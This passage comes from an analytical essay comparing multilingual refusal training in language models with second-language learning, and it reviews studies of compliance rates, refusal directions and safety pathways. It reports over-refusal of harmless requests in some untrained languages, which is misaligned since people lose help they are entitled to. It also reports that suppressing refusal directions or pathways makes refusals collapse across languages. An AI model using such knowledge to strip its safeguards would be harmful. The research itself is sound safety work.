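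It is also unclear how much of the remaining gap comes from the choice of language. Balanced training used 12 times as many examples as English-only training, and the researchers did not train a model on 34,668 English pairs for comparison. The mix of six high-resource languages gives some idea of what that might show. It had six times as many examples as English-only training and none in Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian or Latvian, but it lowered average compliance in those languages from 9.06% to 5.18%, almost halfway to the balanced result. The improvement could come from the extra examples or from the variety of languages.

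Some of the differences may also be chance, because the researchers report only one run of each mix. The 70B model complied with 8.25% of Polish requests after training on every language except English, but with only 2.12% after training on English alone. There is no obvious reason why adding Polish refusals would make a model worse at refusing in Polish. If a single run can be off by six points, the English-only figures for Latvian and Lithuanian may not differ much from the balanced ones, although the gap in Slovenian is probably too large to be chance.

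### The smaller model refused, but often in the wrong language

On the 8B model, English-only training did slightly better than balanced training. Average compliance in the six lower-resource languages fell from 58.99% to 3.29% with English-only training and to 5.98% with balanced training. The paper's text describes balanced training as best for both models, but this doesn't match its figures for the 8B model. English-only training also did better on a separate test with prompts meant to provoke toxic answers (0.99% against 2.23% across all 12 languages).

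However, the English-trained 8B model often stopped replying in the user's language. Before training, it answered 84.4% of requests in the lower-resource languages in the language of the request. English-only training cut this to 47.3%, and balanced training to 70.3%. The worst case was Slovak, which fell from 73.8% to 23.4% with English-only training. Spanish and Portuguese stayed above 99%. The 70B model almost always replied in the right language, whatever its training.

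Most of the other replies were probably in English, though Krasnodębska and colleagues don't say. They found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the safest of the released models they tested, almost always refuses with the same English sentence, whatever the language of the request. It is fair to count an English refusal as safe when someone asks in Slovak for a fake bank message, because they still don't get the message. But the refusal is less useful to a Slovak speaker who reads no English and wants to know why the model refused.

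Refusing and switching language seem to go together. The 8B model was also trained on each language separately. The Italian and Portuguese versions replied in Slovak to 79% and 71% of the harmful Slovak requests, and complied with about a quarter of them. The French version replied in Slovak to only 8% and complied with 2%. A likely explanation is that the model writes harmful answers in the user's language and switches to another language when it refuses. If so, a low share of Slovak replies partly reflects refusals.

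English-only training may simply have made the 8B model less willing or able to answer anything in Latvian. The researchers also gave the models 50 harmless tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence or writing a polite request, and had another model score the answers from 1 to 5. In the lower-resource languages, the 8B model's average score for correctness was 2.05 before training, 1.71 after balanced training and 1.14 after English-only training. A score of 1.14 means that hardly any answer did what the task required. The answers may have been in the wrong language, badly written, or refusals. The researchers did not measure over-refusal, so it is unclear how many were refusals.

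### Does the language of the training matter?

Each single-language version of the 8B model learned from the same number of examples in a different language, so these versions can also be compared. The table gives their harmful compliance rates in per cent. The averages in the last column come from the researchers' figures for all 144 combinations of training and test language.

| Language | Trained and tested in this language | Trained in English, tested in this language | Trained in this language, average in the other 11 |
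|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9 | – | 2.7 |
| French | 1.1 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| German | 1.2 | 1.7 | 6.2 |
| Polish | 3.4 | 2.0 | 8.6 |
| Czech | 1.2 | 2.4 | 8.9 |
| Spanish | 0.8 | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| Italian | 4.7 | 2.9 | 11.4 |
| Slovenian | 1.6 | 2.1 | 11.6 |
| Slovak | 5.0 | 3.6 | 11.7 |
| Portuguese | 4.9 | 0.4 | 12.1 |
| Lithuanian | 5.0 | 3.4 | 16.0 |
| Latvian | 8.1 | 6.2 | 22.0 |

The English-trained model complied with 6.16% of harmful Latvian requests, while the Latvian-trained model complied with 35% of harmful English ones. The untrained model was more compliant in English to begin with, which accounts for a little of this gap. English training removed 89% of the compliance in Latvian, while Latvian training removed 53% of the compliance in English, so English was still clearly the better language to train in. For seven of the other 11 languages, English examples worked better than the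 same number of examples in the language itself. This differs from second-language learning, where people learn more of a language by studying it than by studying another one.

The single-language models meet one of Jarvis's tests for transfer, that different first languages should lead to different behaviour. It is less clear that the results meet another, that learners with the same first language should behave alike. After identical English training, the 8B model complied with 2.09% of Slovenian requests and the 70B model with 19.80%, though this is not quite a fair comparison because the models differ in more than size. Under a third test, a model that fails to refuse requests about insurance fraud in Latvian after Latvian training should also fail to refuse them in English, but the published results do not break compliance down in this way.

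They do allow a cruder comparison of overall rates. The models that refused less reliably in their own training language also tended to refuse less reliably in the other 11. The correlation between the first and last columns of the table is about 0.86, or 0.74 without Latvian. This suggests that Latvian training had a weaker effect in every language, including Latvian. The pattern can be explained without assuming a Latvian way of refusing that fits English badly.

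The model may learn less from examples in a language it knows less well. On Global MMLU, a set of exam questions in many languages, the 8B model scored 64.5% in English and 40.9% in Lithuanian before training, and refusal training in Lithuanian carried over much less well than training in English. This explanation fits the languages in between poorly. The model scored 55.6% in Portuguese and 48.7% in Polish, yet Polish training carried over better. Across the nine languages with scores, the correlation between exam results and compliance in other languages is about −0.74, but it disappears without English and Lithuanian, so how well the model knows the training language probably explains the results for those two languages and little else.

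### Old refusals, synthetic data and automatic judges

English might have another advantage because the altered models had once been through Meta's safety training, and disabling a model's refusals doesn't necessarily erase everything that produced them. A few thousand English examples might reactivate refusal behavior that already worked in several languages. This was especially likely for the 70B model. Its original version had written the refusals in the training pairs and its altered version had written the harmful answers, so the pairs in effect trained the altered model to answer as the original did.

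The language of the replies gives some support to this idea. After training only on German refusals, the 8B model replied in German to just 17% of harmful German requests. This training included no refusals in other languages, so a habit of refusing in another language, presumably English, most likely came from the model's earlier training.

Refusals left over from the original safety training can't explain the whole effect, though. The original 8B model, with Meta's safety training intact, complied with 18.49% of harmful requests in the six lower-resource languages. After losing its refusals and relearning them from English examples, it complied with 3.29%. English training therefore added something the model didn't have before, at least for requests of the kind in this test. The 70B model did worse after English-only training than it had originally, complying with 9.06% of requests instead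 of 4.42%. In Li and colleagues' experiment, mGPT had no safety training to reactivate, and its toxic output still fell in other languages, although it learned something simpler than refusing.

Language models wrote both the training and test requests through the same process. Real users may phrase requests differently, in ways that vary by language and culture, so carry-over may be weaker outside the experiment. The training pairs also varied in quality. When a researcher read 100 pairs per language in machine translation, every refusal was genuine, but the supposedly harmful answer was dangerous in 96 of the Polish pairs and only 63 of the Latvian ones. A model learns little about harm from a pair of two safe answers. But pair quality alone doesn't explain why Latvian training worked badly, because the French count was also 63 and French training carried over nearly as well as English.

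Two automatic judges scored the answers, and a third settled disagreements. The first two had also helped to select the training pairs, so the models may have learned to produce answers that suit those particular judges. The choice of judges can greatly affect the results. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, report that the released Llama 3.1 8B model complied with 49.5% of Bengali and 37.8% of Swahili requests on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts. Neuwinger and colleagues tested the same model on the same benchmark and found an average of 4.3% for Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The two groups used different judges, and perhaps different settings for generating answers. The 88% share is more reliable than the rates used to calculate it, because a judge that is too strict or too lenient distorts all of those rates in the same direction. The share would still be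 wrong if the judges were worse at spotting harmful answers in Slovenian than in Polish.

### Other experiments from 2026

Training on English can also help when it changes very little of the model. In *One Anchor for All*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied models that accept both images and text. They identified neurons that respond to harmful requests in English and at least one other language, whether the harm is in the image or the text, and trained only those neurons, about 0.03% of the parameters, on English safety examples. When the harm was in the text, average compliance in six languages fell from 18.43% to 5.86% for a Qwen model, from 14.65% to 2.80% for a Llama model and from 26.82% to 5.73% for a Gemma model.

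After training, the Gemma model complied with 12.5% of such requests in English and with under 6% in each of Chinese, French, German, Japanese and Spanish. This is the opposite of what we would expect if refusals were weaker outside English. But the test favored English-only training, because the researchers used prompts in all six languages to choose which neurons to train, and all six have plenty of digital text. The results don't show whether the training would work in languages with little digital text, such as Zulu.

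Neuwinger and colleagues trained models on safety data in 44 languages and tested them in 16 others, including Zulu. The Llama model's compliance fell from 16.0% to 2.1% in the untrained languages, almost the same as in the trained ones (16.0% to 2.0%). Refusals can therefore carry over to languages with no training examples, although 44 languages are a much better basis for this than one. Some results differed from these averages. In Zulu, the Llama model's compliance fell from 26.9% to 6.4%, but Apertus 8B's fell only from 12.4% to 9.7%.

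This experiment also measured over-refusal, which would count as negative transfer in the analogy. In English, the Llama model refused slightly fewer harmless requests after training than before (5.8% against 6.4%). In Irish, which was not among the training languages, the rate rose from 0% to 14.8%, and in Icelandic from 8.3% to 16.4%. It fell in other untrained languages, such as Armenian. Some of these rates may be based on few answers. But it is possible for a model to learn to refuse in a language without training examples and still not learn when to refuse in that language.

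The same group tested a public model trained on data from Krasnodębska and colleagues. The model complied with almost none of the MultiJail prompts, even in Arabic, Thai and Swahili, which were not in that data. There was no matching test on harmless requests, so this may just be over-refusal.

Refusals can also weaken across languages when training doesn't target them. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that further training on harmless data changed how often models answered harmful requests, depending on both the training language and the test language. In some combinations, compliance rose fourfold. Training in languages other than English often changed the models' internal representations less than training in English did, yet it could still make a model answer too much or refuse too much. Differences between training languages therefore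 need not come from how people refuse in those languages, since they appear even when the training examples contain no harmful requests.

### Interference from English or missing practice?

These experiments support the claim that refusals carry over from English. The size of the effect varies with the model, the language and the way of measuring, but in the one detailed test with refusals, training in English alone achieved most of what training in every language achieved. The experiments give much less support to the idea that English interferes, as a first language does when a German speaker says "informations". The single-language comparison covered 11 languages besides English. Leaving aside training in the language itself, compliance was lowest after English training for eight of them and after French training for the other three. If English interfered with refusals in Slovak or Latvian,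 training in a more closely related language should usually have worked better. Lithuanian is Latvian's closest living relative, but the Lithuanian-trained model complied with 13.8% of Latvian requests, more than twice as many as the English-trained one.

Selinker's transfer of training, in which learners make errors because of what their lessons left out, better describes the gap that remained in the 70B model. That gap nearly disappeared when the training data covered all 12 languages, and nothing in the results ties it to a feature of English. The match is imperfect because examples in other high-resource languages also closed almost half of the gap. Practice at refusing in German and Spanish may well have helped the model refuse in Slovenian, whereas more drills with "he" would not have taught Selinker's learners to say "she".

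Lack of practice also does not explain the differences between languages. After English-only refusal training, the 70B model complied with 2% of harmful requests in Polish and 20% in Slovenian, although the two are related Slavic languages and the training included neither.

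## Whether a model's languages share one refusal mechanism

Refusals learned in English can carry over to Slovenian whether the model has one refusal mechanism for both languages or a separate one for each. Psychologists have asked a similar question about how bilingual people store what they know.

### One store of meanings or two

Cummins argued that academic skills carry over between a bilingual child's languages, and he compared those languages to two peaks of one iceberg. Pronunciation, vocabulary and grammar are separate and visible, while academic skills lie below the waterline, in a common underlying proficiency. He rejected the alternative, a separate underlying proficiency for each language. The comparison does not cover how a word in either language leads to its meaning.

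In 1994, Judith Kroll and Erika Stewart proposed the revised hierarchical model, which has one store of concepts and a separate store of words for each language. First-language words have strong links to concepts, but learners at first reach the meaning of a second-language word through its translation. An English speaker who has just started Dutch reads *hond*, thinks of "dog" and only then of the animal. Direct links between second-language words and concepts grow stronger with practice but remain weaker than those of the first language.

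Kroll and Stewart asked fluent Dutch–English bilinguals to translate lists of words, some grouped by meaning and others mixed. Grouping slowed translation from Dutch, their first language, into English, but not from English into Dutch. Kroll and Stewart concluded that translation into the second language goes through meaning, where related words interfere with each other, and that translation into the first language mostly relies on direct links between words.

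Later experiments found effects of meaning in both directions. In 2010 Marc Brysbaert and Wouter Duyck argued that psychologists should abandon the model. When a bilingual reads, words from both languages compete as if they were in one store, and second-language words seem to be linked to their meanings more directly than the model allows. Kroll and three colleagues replied that the model concerns producing words more than recognising them. The dispute is mainly about words, and both sides accept that a bilingual's languages share most of their concepts.

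A model could likewise have a single representation of harm for all its languages, but harmful requests in some languages could still activate it less reliably than those in English.

### Meanings that pass through English

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. After each layer, it has several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. Normally only the last layer's activations go into the step that picks the next token. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) used a technique called the logit lens, which applies that step to earlier layers as well, to see which word the model would have produced if it had stopped there.

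When Llama 3.1 70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the middle layers pointed to "water", "lake" and "sun" before the later layers produced *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*. Across four models, nouns and verbs often passed through English in this way. Grammatical words such as *du* mostly did not, at least in Llama and in Aya, a model built for 23 languages. In Mandarin, the share of words that passed through an English equivalent ranged from 41% in Aya to 71% in Gemma 2 27B, whose training was the least multilingual.

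The English-like representations also affect what the models write. Schut and her co-authors steered the models towards a topic, such as animals, by adding to their activations a pattern computed from sentences about that topic. Patterns computed from English sentences generally worked better than patterns from the language the model was writing in. In this respect the models are rather like beginners in Kroll and Stewart's model, who reach Dutch words through English ones.

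However, the logit lens can only output words from the model's vocabulary, and much of that vocabulary is English. A concept that belongs to no language might lie closest to an English word. Schut and colleagues also found some evidence for shared concepts. Blending the activations for "the capital of Canada" in English and Dutch mainly changed the language of the answer and had little effect on accuracy. Their five languages, including English, all belong to the top two of Joshi and colleagues' six classes, so the results may not apply to Zulu.

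English also appears in the middle of at least one model's refusals. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and the major Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers. When it replied in an Indian language, 90% to 95% of the characters in its reasoning were basic Latin. About halfway through its 19 layers, the logit lens already showed words such as "unfortunately" and "harmful".

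### The refusal direction

The refusal direction missing from Krasnodębska and colleagues' starting models is a difference between two averages. Researchers record a model's activations at one layer, near the end of each request, and subtract the average for a harmless set from the average for a harmful one:

$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average list of activations for each set, and $d$ is the direction. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that refusals of English requests depend heavily on this single direction.

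Each language gives its own direction. If harm looks the same to the model in German and Thai, the two directions should be parallel, which researchers check with cosine similarity:

$$\cos(d_1, d_2) = \frac{d_1 \cdot d_2}{\lVert d_1 \rVert \, \lVert d_2 \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) machine-translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 other languages and found that the refusal directions for the different languages were roughly parallel.

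They then changed how strongly the direction was present in the models' activations. Suppressing the English direction made refusals collapse in the other languages too, and suppressing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai requests had much the same effect. Strengthening the English direction increased refusals. In Gemma 2 9B, it lowered compliance with harmful requests to zero in most languages and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. If each language had its own refusal mechanism, a change computed from English alone would be unlikely to have these effects in other languages.

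The set-up somewhat favoured finding a shared direction. To compute each language's direction, the researchers kept only the harmful requests that the model already leaned towards refusing. The harmful and harmless requests also came from different datasets, so part of each direction may reflect topic or style. But a difference in style would not by itself make a model refuse, so the interventions are better evidence than the parallel directions.

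If languages share a refusal direction, it is less obvious why models refuse less often outside English. Wang and colleagues suggest that harmful and harmless requests lie closer together there. They measured this with the silhouette score, a standard measure of how well two groups separate. For a single request it is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where $a$ is the average distance to requests of the same kind and $b$ the average distance to requests of the other kind. Suppose a harmful request lies 10 units from other harmful requests on average and 15 from harmless ones. Its score is 5/15, or 0.33. If the harmless ones were only 10.5 units away, it would be about 0.05, and the two groups would nearly overlap. A language's score is the average over all requests.

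| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.218 | 0.227 | 0.241 | 0.317 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.389 | 0.241 | 0.196 | 0.214 | 0.288 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.306 | 0.288 | 0.283 | 0.276 | 0.230 |

English has the highest score in every model, as it should if the explanation is right. But Yoruba has the second-highest score in Llama and Qwen, yet both models answer most harmful requests in Yoruba. Llama complied with 83% of them and with under 4% of the German ones, although German has a lower score than Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute Yoruba's score to how tightly its harmful requests cluster. They may be right, but that would make the score a poor guide to whether a model will refuse.

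### Three languages with less data

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir and repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B. Joshi and colleagues put Belarusian in class 3 and Tajik and Bashkir in class 1. English had a separation score of 0.356 in this model. The table shows the new languages' separation scores and their harmful compliance rates before and after Ivanova strengthened the English direction.

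| Language | Separation score | Compliance before | Compliance after | Proportional reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 96% |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 53% |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 53% |

The last column divides the fall in compliance by the starting rate. For Belarusian, this is (0.24 − 0.01) / 0.24, or about 0.96. By this measure, the English direction worked much better in Belarusian, where harmful and harmless requests were also further apart. But compliance fell by only 23 percentage points in Belarusian, compared with 47 in Bashkir and 49 in Tajik. The English direction affects refusals in all three languages, but the model still answered over 40% of harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik. These figures cover only harmful requests, so some of the new refusals may be indiscriminate.

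Directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik requests had no reliable effect on refusals in any language, including their own. At the layer Ivanova used, the Belarusian direction was close to parallel with the English one, while the Bashkir direction was almost exactly perpendicular to it (a cosine of −0.01). The Bashkir direction aligned better with the English one at later layers, and the Tajik direction did so at earlier layers.

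This may not mean that the model has a separate refusal mechanism for Bashkir. The model hardly ever refuses in Bashkir, so a direction computed from Bashkir requests may mostly reflect something other than refusal. The results also come from only one model and three languages. Ivanova checked the machine translations through Russian, Turkish and Farsi, a method that is least reliable for Bashkir. A garbled request might lie close to harmless ones simply because it is garbled.

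Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, avoided that problem by having native speakers correct the translations into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They measured how much of the English direction each language retained:

$$\text{retained} = \frac{d_{\text{English}} \cdot d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{English}} \cdot d_{\text{English}}}$$

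The share retained is 100% if the two directions are identical, and it falls if the other language's direction is shorter or points elsewhere. Across the four languages and three models, it was under 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations, and negative in six of those. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Having native speakers rewrite the requests to suit local culture made little difference, so unfamiliar cultural references were probably not the main obstacle.

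Oppong and colleagues conclude that there is no universal representation of harm, at least in these languages. But they analysed activations without testing whether changing them affected refusals. Their main figures also come from the same layer in every model, which can make two languages look less alike than they are, since the Bashkir and Tajik directions matched English best at other layers.

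### Harm that registers too faintly

A model that answers a harmful request may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm but not refused. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tried to distinguish these cases in 23 languages. They computed one direction from ten high-resource languages and scored every request by how far its activations lay along it. In most languages, a random harmful request outscored a random harmless one in the same language more than 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These included some languages in which the models rarely refused.

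The scores for harmful requests were lower in the low-resource languages, though. The numbers in this example are invented, but they show the pattern that Aziz and colleagues describe. Suppose harmful English requests score around 8, harmless ones score around 2, and the model refuses anything above 5. If harmful requests in Amharic score around 4 and harmless ones around 0, a threshold of 2 would separate them well, but the model's threshold is still 5, so it answers nearly everything.

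This also helps explain the low separation scores. The silhouette score measures distance across all several thousand activations, most of which have little to do with harm, so two groups can overlap heavily overall and still differ consistently along one direction.

If the information is present but too weak, strengthening it in the right cases should help. For six low-resource languages, including Swahili and Amharic, Aziz and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's activations, using examples from high-resource languages plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in the target language. They strengthened the direction when the classifier marked a request as harmful and suppressed it otherwise. Across three models, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 9.8% to 12.7%. The models became better at distinguishing harmful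 requests from harmless ones, which could not be concluded from Ivanova's figures.

The models still answered a third of harmful requests. In Gemma, the classifier had missed 94% of the requests that the model answered. In Qwen, the classifier had caught 68% of them, but the model answered anyway. More examples might help Gemma recognise harm, but in Qwen something also goes wrong between recognising harm and refusing.

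These results conflict with those of Oppong and colleagues, who studied some of the same languages in similar models. Aziz and colleagues have the stronger case because they chose the layer where the direction had the most effect on refusals and showed that changing it altered the models' answers. But like Wang and colleagues, they took harmful and harmless requests from different sources, so some of the separation may come from topic or style. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, used harmless requests that closely matched the harmful ones in structure and length. They could still tell the two apart from the activations in most of 18 languages, though barely better than chance in Yoruba and Zulu. In the languages with the least data, the activations may not encode harm.

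Sarvam-30B, by contrast, represents harm well in all its languages. Kompella and Mahajan compared harm directions from the middle of the network for English and five Indian languages. The cosine similarity was about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages and 0.95 among the Indian languages. But the directions were only about two thirds as long in the Indian languages as in English, so the signal was similar but weaker.

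The harm direction was nearly at right angles, at every layer, to the change in activations when the model actually refused. That change was largest near the end of the network. Recognising harm and producing a refusal therefore seem to be different processes in this model. They are connected, because strengthening the harm direction throughout an answer made the model refuse 65% of the harmful Indian-language requests it had previously answered, and only 4% of harmless ones. The samples were small. Sarvam's developers also built the model specifically for these languages, so Twi or Bashkir may well fare worse in other models.

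### What the languages share

A direction summarises a whole layer, but the parts that produce it may differ between languages. Miao and colleagues looked for those parts in English and nine other languages. They identified neurons that contributed to refusals of harmful requests but not to ordinary answers. They counted two such neurons in neighbouring layers as linked if the two became active together or if changing one affected the other, and called the linked neurons safety pathways.

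Each language shared a small part of its safety pathways with English, and languages that shared more tended to refuse more harmful requests. Disrupting the shared pathways in Qwen3-8B raised average compliance with harmful requests in languages other than English from 33% to 92%, while disrupting the same number of random pathways barely changed it. Oddly, disrupting all of a language's safety pathways, including the shared ones, raised compliance only to 83%. So the shared pathways affect refusal, but the size of the increase is not a reliable measure of how much.

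Miao and colleagues also trained only the safety pathways, under 1% of the parameters, on harmful requests in several languages with safe answers. When they left a language out of the training, Gemma's compliance in it still fell, from an average of 10.1% to 3.9% on MultiJail, as one would expect if the languages share a mechanism. In Qwen3-8B, training the safety pathways cut MultiJail compliance from 28.1% to 8.3%, while training an equal number of random ones cut it only to 26.9%. But in Llama 3.1 8B, training random pathways worked nearly as well, cutting compliance from 31.9% to 9.0%, against 5.0% for the safety pathways. Refusals can evidently spread between Llama's languages without training the safety pathways specifically.

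How much the languages share also depends on the layer. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, broke the activations of three models into thousands of features and picked out those that best predicted harmful or safe answers in eight languages. The languages shared these features most in the middle layers, but the features predicted the answers best in the late ones. English was the least similar to the other languages. This is surprising if the other languages reach a refusal through English, but it fits Sarvam's pattern, in which the Indian languages resembled each other more than they resembled English.

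In Llama and Qwen, the late safety features also lay close to features that mark the text's language, and changing the safety features could change the language of the reply. In Gemma, the two sets were mostly separate. The overlap in Llama might help explain why the Llama 8B model that Krasnodębska and colleagues trained in English so often switched language when it refused, but nobody has tested this.

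Kompella and Mahajan found a similar split in Sarvam-30B. Most of its layers contain 128 small groups of parameters, called experts, and use only six of them for each token. For each language, the researchers listed the ten experts in each layer whose use best predicted that a request was harmful. English shared five to seven of its ten with each Indian language in the middle of the network, but at most two in the last layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B, another model of this type, showed the same pattern.

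These studies support a weaker version of the claim that refusals carry over through something the languages share. The models seem to have largely shared representations of harm in the middle layers, at least for languages they handle reasonably well, and more language-specific processing closer to the output. This resembles Kroll and Stewart's model of shared concepts and separate words, and in both cases weaker languages have weaker links to what is shared. The resemblance is only rough, because a refusal depends on judging a whole request rather than finding one word.

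### Understanding the request and answering it

A Polish speaker asked in English to help write the fake bank message will probably understand what the message is for. If she makes a mistake, it will be in her reply, which might sound too blunt or too apologetic. A model that fails in Bashkir usually goes wrong earlier. It detects the harm too weakly or not at all, and writes the message as well as its Bashkir allows. The analogy with second-language learning therefore compares errors at two different stages.

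A model may understand a request but fail to recognise that it is harmful. Miao and colleagues point to a model that answered a general-knowledge question correctly in one language and then complied with a harmful request in the same language. One example is weak evidence, but Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*. They gave ten models a request and a web address, and recorded whether each model fetched the page and how it then answered. Four commercial models fetched the page for about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo, but for harmful requests they did so 39% of the time in English and 73% in Igbo. The models could evidently follow instructions in Igbo, but they distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones much less than in English.

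Once these models had fetched a page, they also gave harmful answers more often in four lower-resource languages than in English (61% against 47%). Four smaller models gave them less often in those languages than in English (53% against 64%), with most of the drop on requests they had failed to understand. When Nawal and colleagues required the smaller models to answer in Chinese or Hindi, only 40% of the harmless answers were genuine refusals. In just over half, the model said something useless or blamed language difficulties. A model is therefore most dangerous in a language it knows well enough to carry out a request but not well enough to refuse it.

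People can also understand every word of a request and miss its point. In the 1980s Lawrence Bouton gave international students at an American university short dialogues with an implied meaning. In one, a teacher who is asked about a student's paper replies that it was well typed. Native speakers usually take this as criticism, but many of the international students did not. Studies of how learners refuse seldom reveal such errors, because their questionnaires typically describe the situation and make clear that the answer should be no. The idea that learners understand the request and only get the reply wrong may partly come from this method.

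Harm that registers too weakly also has a human counterpart. In 2003 Catherine Harris, Ayşe Ayçiçeği and Jean Berko Gleason measured the skin conductance of Turkish speakers in the United States while they heard or read taboo words and childhood reprimands such as "Shame on you!" The speakers reacted less strongly in English than in Turkish, especially to the reprimands, even though they understood both. This resembles what Aziz and colleagues found more closely than a misplaced apology does, but the consequences differ. People who feel a reprimand less strongly in English still know it is a reprimand and can act on that knowledge. The models' activations also contained information about harm, but in low-resource languages the models still answered more than half of the harmful requests.

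## Whether the gaps fall where learners' errors fall

Models refuse least reliably in languages like Yoruba and Bashkir, which have little digital text and also differ greatly from English. Either fact could explain the result. Refusal gaps should grow with a language's distance from English if they resemble negative transfer, and with the scarcity of its training text if they reflect exposure. Telling these explanations apart requires languages with only one of the two features, such as Afrikaans, which has relatively little text but is close to English, and Japanese, which has plenty of text but is distant from it.

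### What exposure alone would look like in people

Human learners' errors depend on the distance between their first language and the new one, not just on exposure. The US Foreign Service Institute, which trains diplomats, schedules about 30 weeks of classes for Spanish, 36 for Swahili, 44 for Polish and 88 for Arabic, Chinese, Japanese or Korean. These courses could all be the same length if exposure alone determined errors, because a diplomat would make about as many mistakes after 30 weeks of Japanese as after 30 weeks of Spanish. Jarvis also found that Finnish-speaking and Swedish-speaking pupils who had the same English lessons wrote English differently.

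Teachers can give two classes the same number of hours of instruction, but released models have been trained on very different amounts of text in each language. Developers rarely publish the figures, so researchers mostly have to compare harmful compliance rates across languages and guess at the cause.

### Compliance rates in 14 languages

Wang and colleagues recorded how often three models answered 572 harmful requests in English and 13 other languages before the models' activations were changed. The table gives the rates as percentages for 11 of the languages, along with each language's resource class from Joshi and colleagues.

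| Language | Family | Class | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Indo-European | 5 | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| Spanish | Indo-European | 5 | 2.4 | 8.7 | 2.6 |
| Dutch | Indo-European | 4 | 3.0 | 16.1 | 1.7 |
| Russian | Indo-European | 4 | 3.8 | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| Polish | Indo-European | 4 | 9.1 | 12.4 | 2.4 |
| Arabic | Afroasiatic | 5 | 6.1 | 16.3 | 3.8 |
| Chinese | Sino-Tibetan | 5 | 11.9 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
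| Japanese | Japonic | 5 | 25.0 | 22.2 | 5.4 |
| Korean | Koreanic | 4 | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 |
| Thai | Kra–Dai | 3 | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| Yoruba | Niger–Congo | 2 | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |

Yoruba fits both predictions, but results in the other languages better fit the prediction based on distance from English. Llama complied with an average of 3.8% of harmful requests in the seven other Indo-European languages (the four in the table plus German, French and Italian) and 16.4% in the five unrelated ones. The averages were 11.8% and 19.6% for Qwen, and 1.9% and 4.9% for Gemma. All three models complied more in Japanese than in Dutch, although Japanese is in a higher resource class. Qwen's developer, Alibaba, trains its models on a great deal of Chinese text, yet Qwen answered more harmful requests in Chinese than in Spanish, Italian or Russian.

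A third possible cause is safety work in languages other than English. Meta officially supports Llama 3.1 in English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Hindi and Thai, and probably concentrated its safety work on those eight languages. This would explain why Llama refused more reliably in Thai than in Japanese or Korean, a difference that distance explains poorly and the amount of text doesn't explain at all. It would also make distance look like a better predictor than it is, since most of the supported languages are European. Released models therefore can't show how refusal training in English alone generalises.

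Krasnodębska and colleagues' experiment partly avoids this problem because it included models that had lost their refusals and relearned them only from English examples. Distance from English cannot explain why the 70B model then did so much worse in Slovenian than in Polish, a related language written in the same alphabet. Polish has more text than Slovenian, but Latvian has less, and the model did better in Latvian than in Slovenian.

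### Tajik, a distant relative of English

In Qwen2.5-14B, Ivanova found the opposite pattern to Wang and colleagues'. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Tajik is Indo-European, like English, while Bashkir is Turkic and Yoruba belongs to neither family. If sharing a family with English helped, the model should have complied less often in Tajik than in Bashkir or Yoruba. Resource class fits these results better, since Belarusian is in class 3, Yoruba in class 2, and Bashkir and Tajik in class 1.

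Tajik is a weaker counterexample than it looks. It shares an ancestor with English, but that ancestor is thousands of years old, and an English speaker hearing Tajik will recognise almost nothing. A family tree is therefore a crude measure of distance. One could reasonably say that Tajik, Bashkir and Yoruba are all about as far from English as a language can be, in which case distance doesn't predict their order.

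The alphabet might matter more than linguistic distance. Tajik is largely mutually intelligible with Farsi, which has far more text, but Tajik is written in Cyrillic and Farsi in Arabic letters. The same word in two alphabets produces different tokens, so a model may not connect the Tajik word with the Farsi one. Cyrillic itself is not the obstacle, because Belarusian uses it too and Yoruba uses the Latin alphabet. Rewriting the Tajik requests in Arabic letters would test this explanation. If the model then refused more of them, distance could not explain the increase, because the language would be the same.

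Tokenisation also makes the two predictions harder to tell apart. Developers build a model's list of tokens from sequences that are frequent in a sample of text, so common English words get a token each. Low-resource languages often need more tokens per word, as Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange note in *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024). How many pieces the tokeniser splits a word into depends largely on how much text in that language the sample contained, even when the word is in an unfamiliar alphabet, which seems to be a matter of distance.

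### Answers that are neither harmful nor refusals

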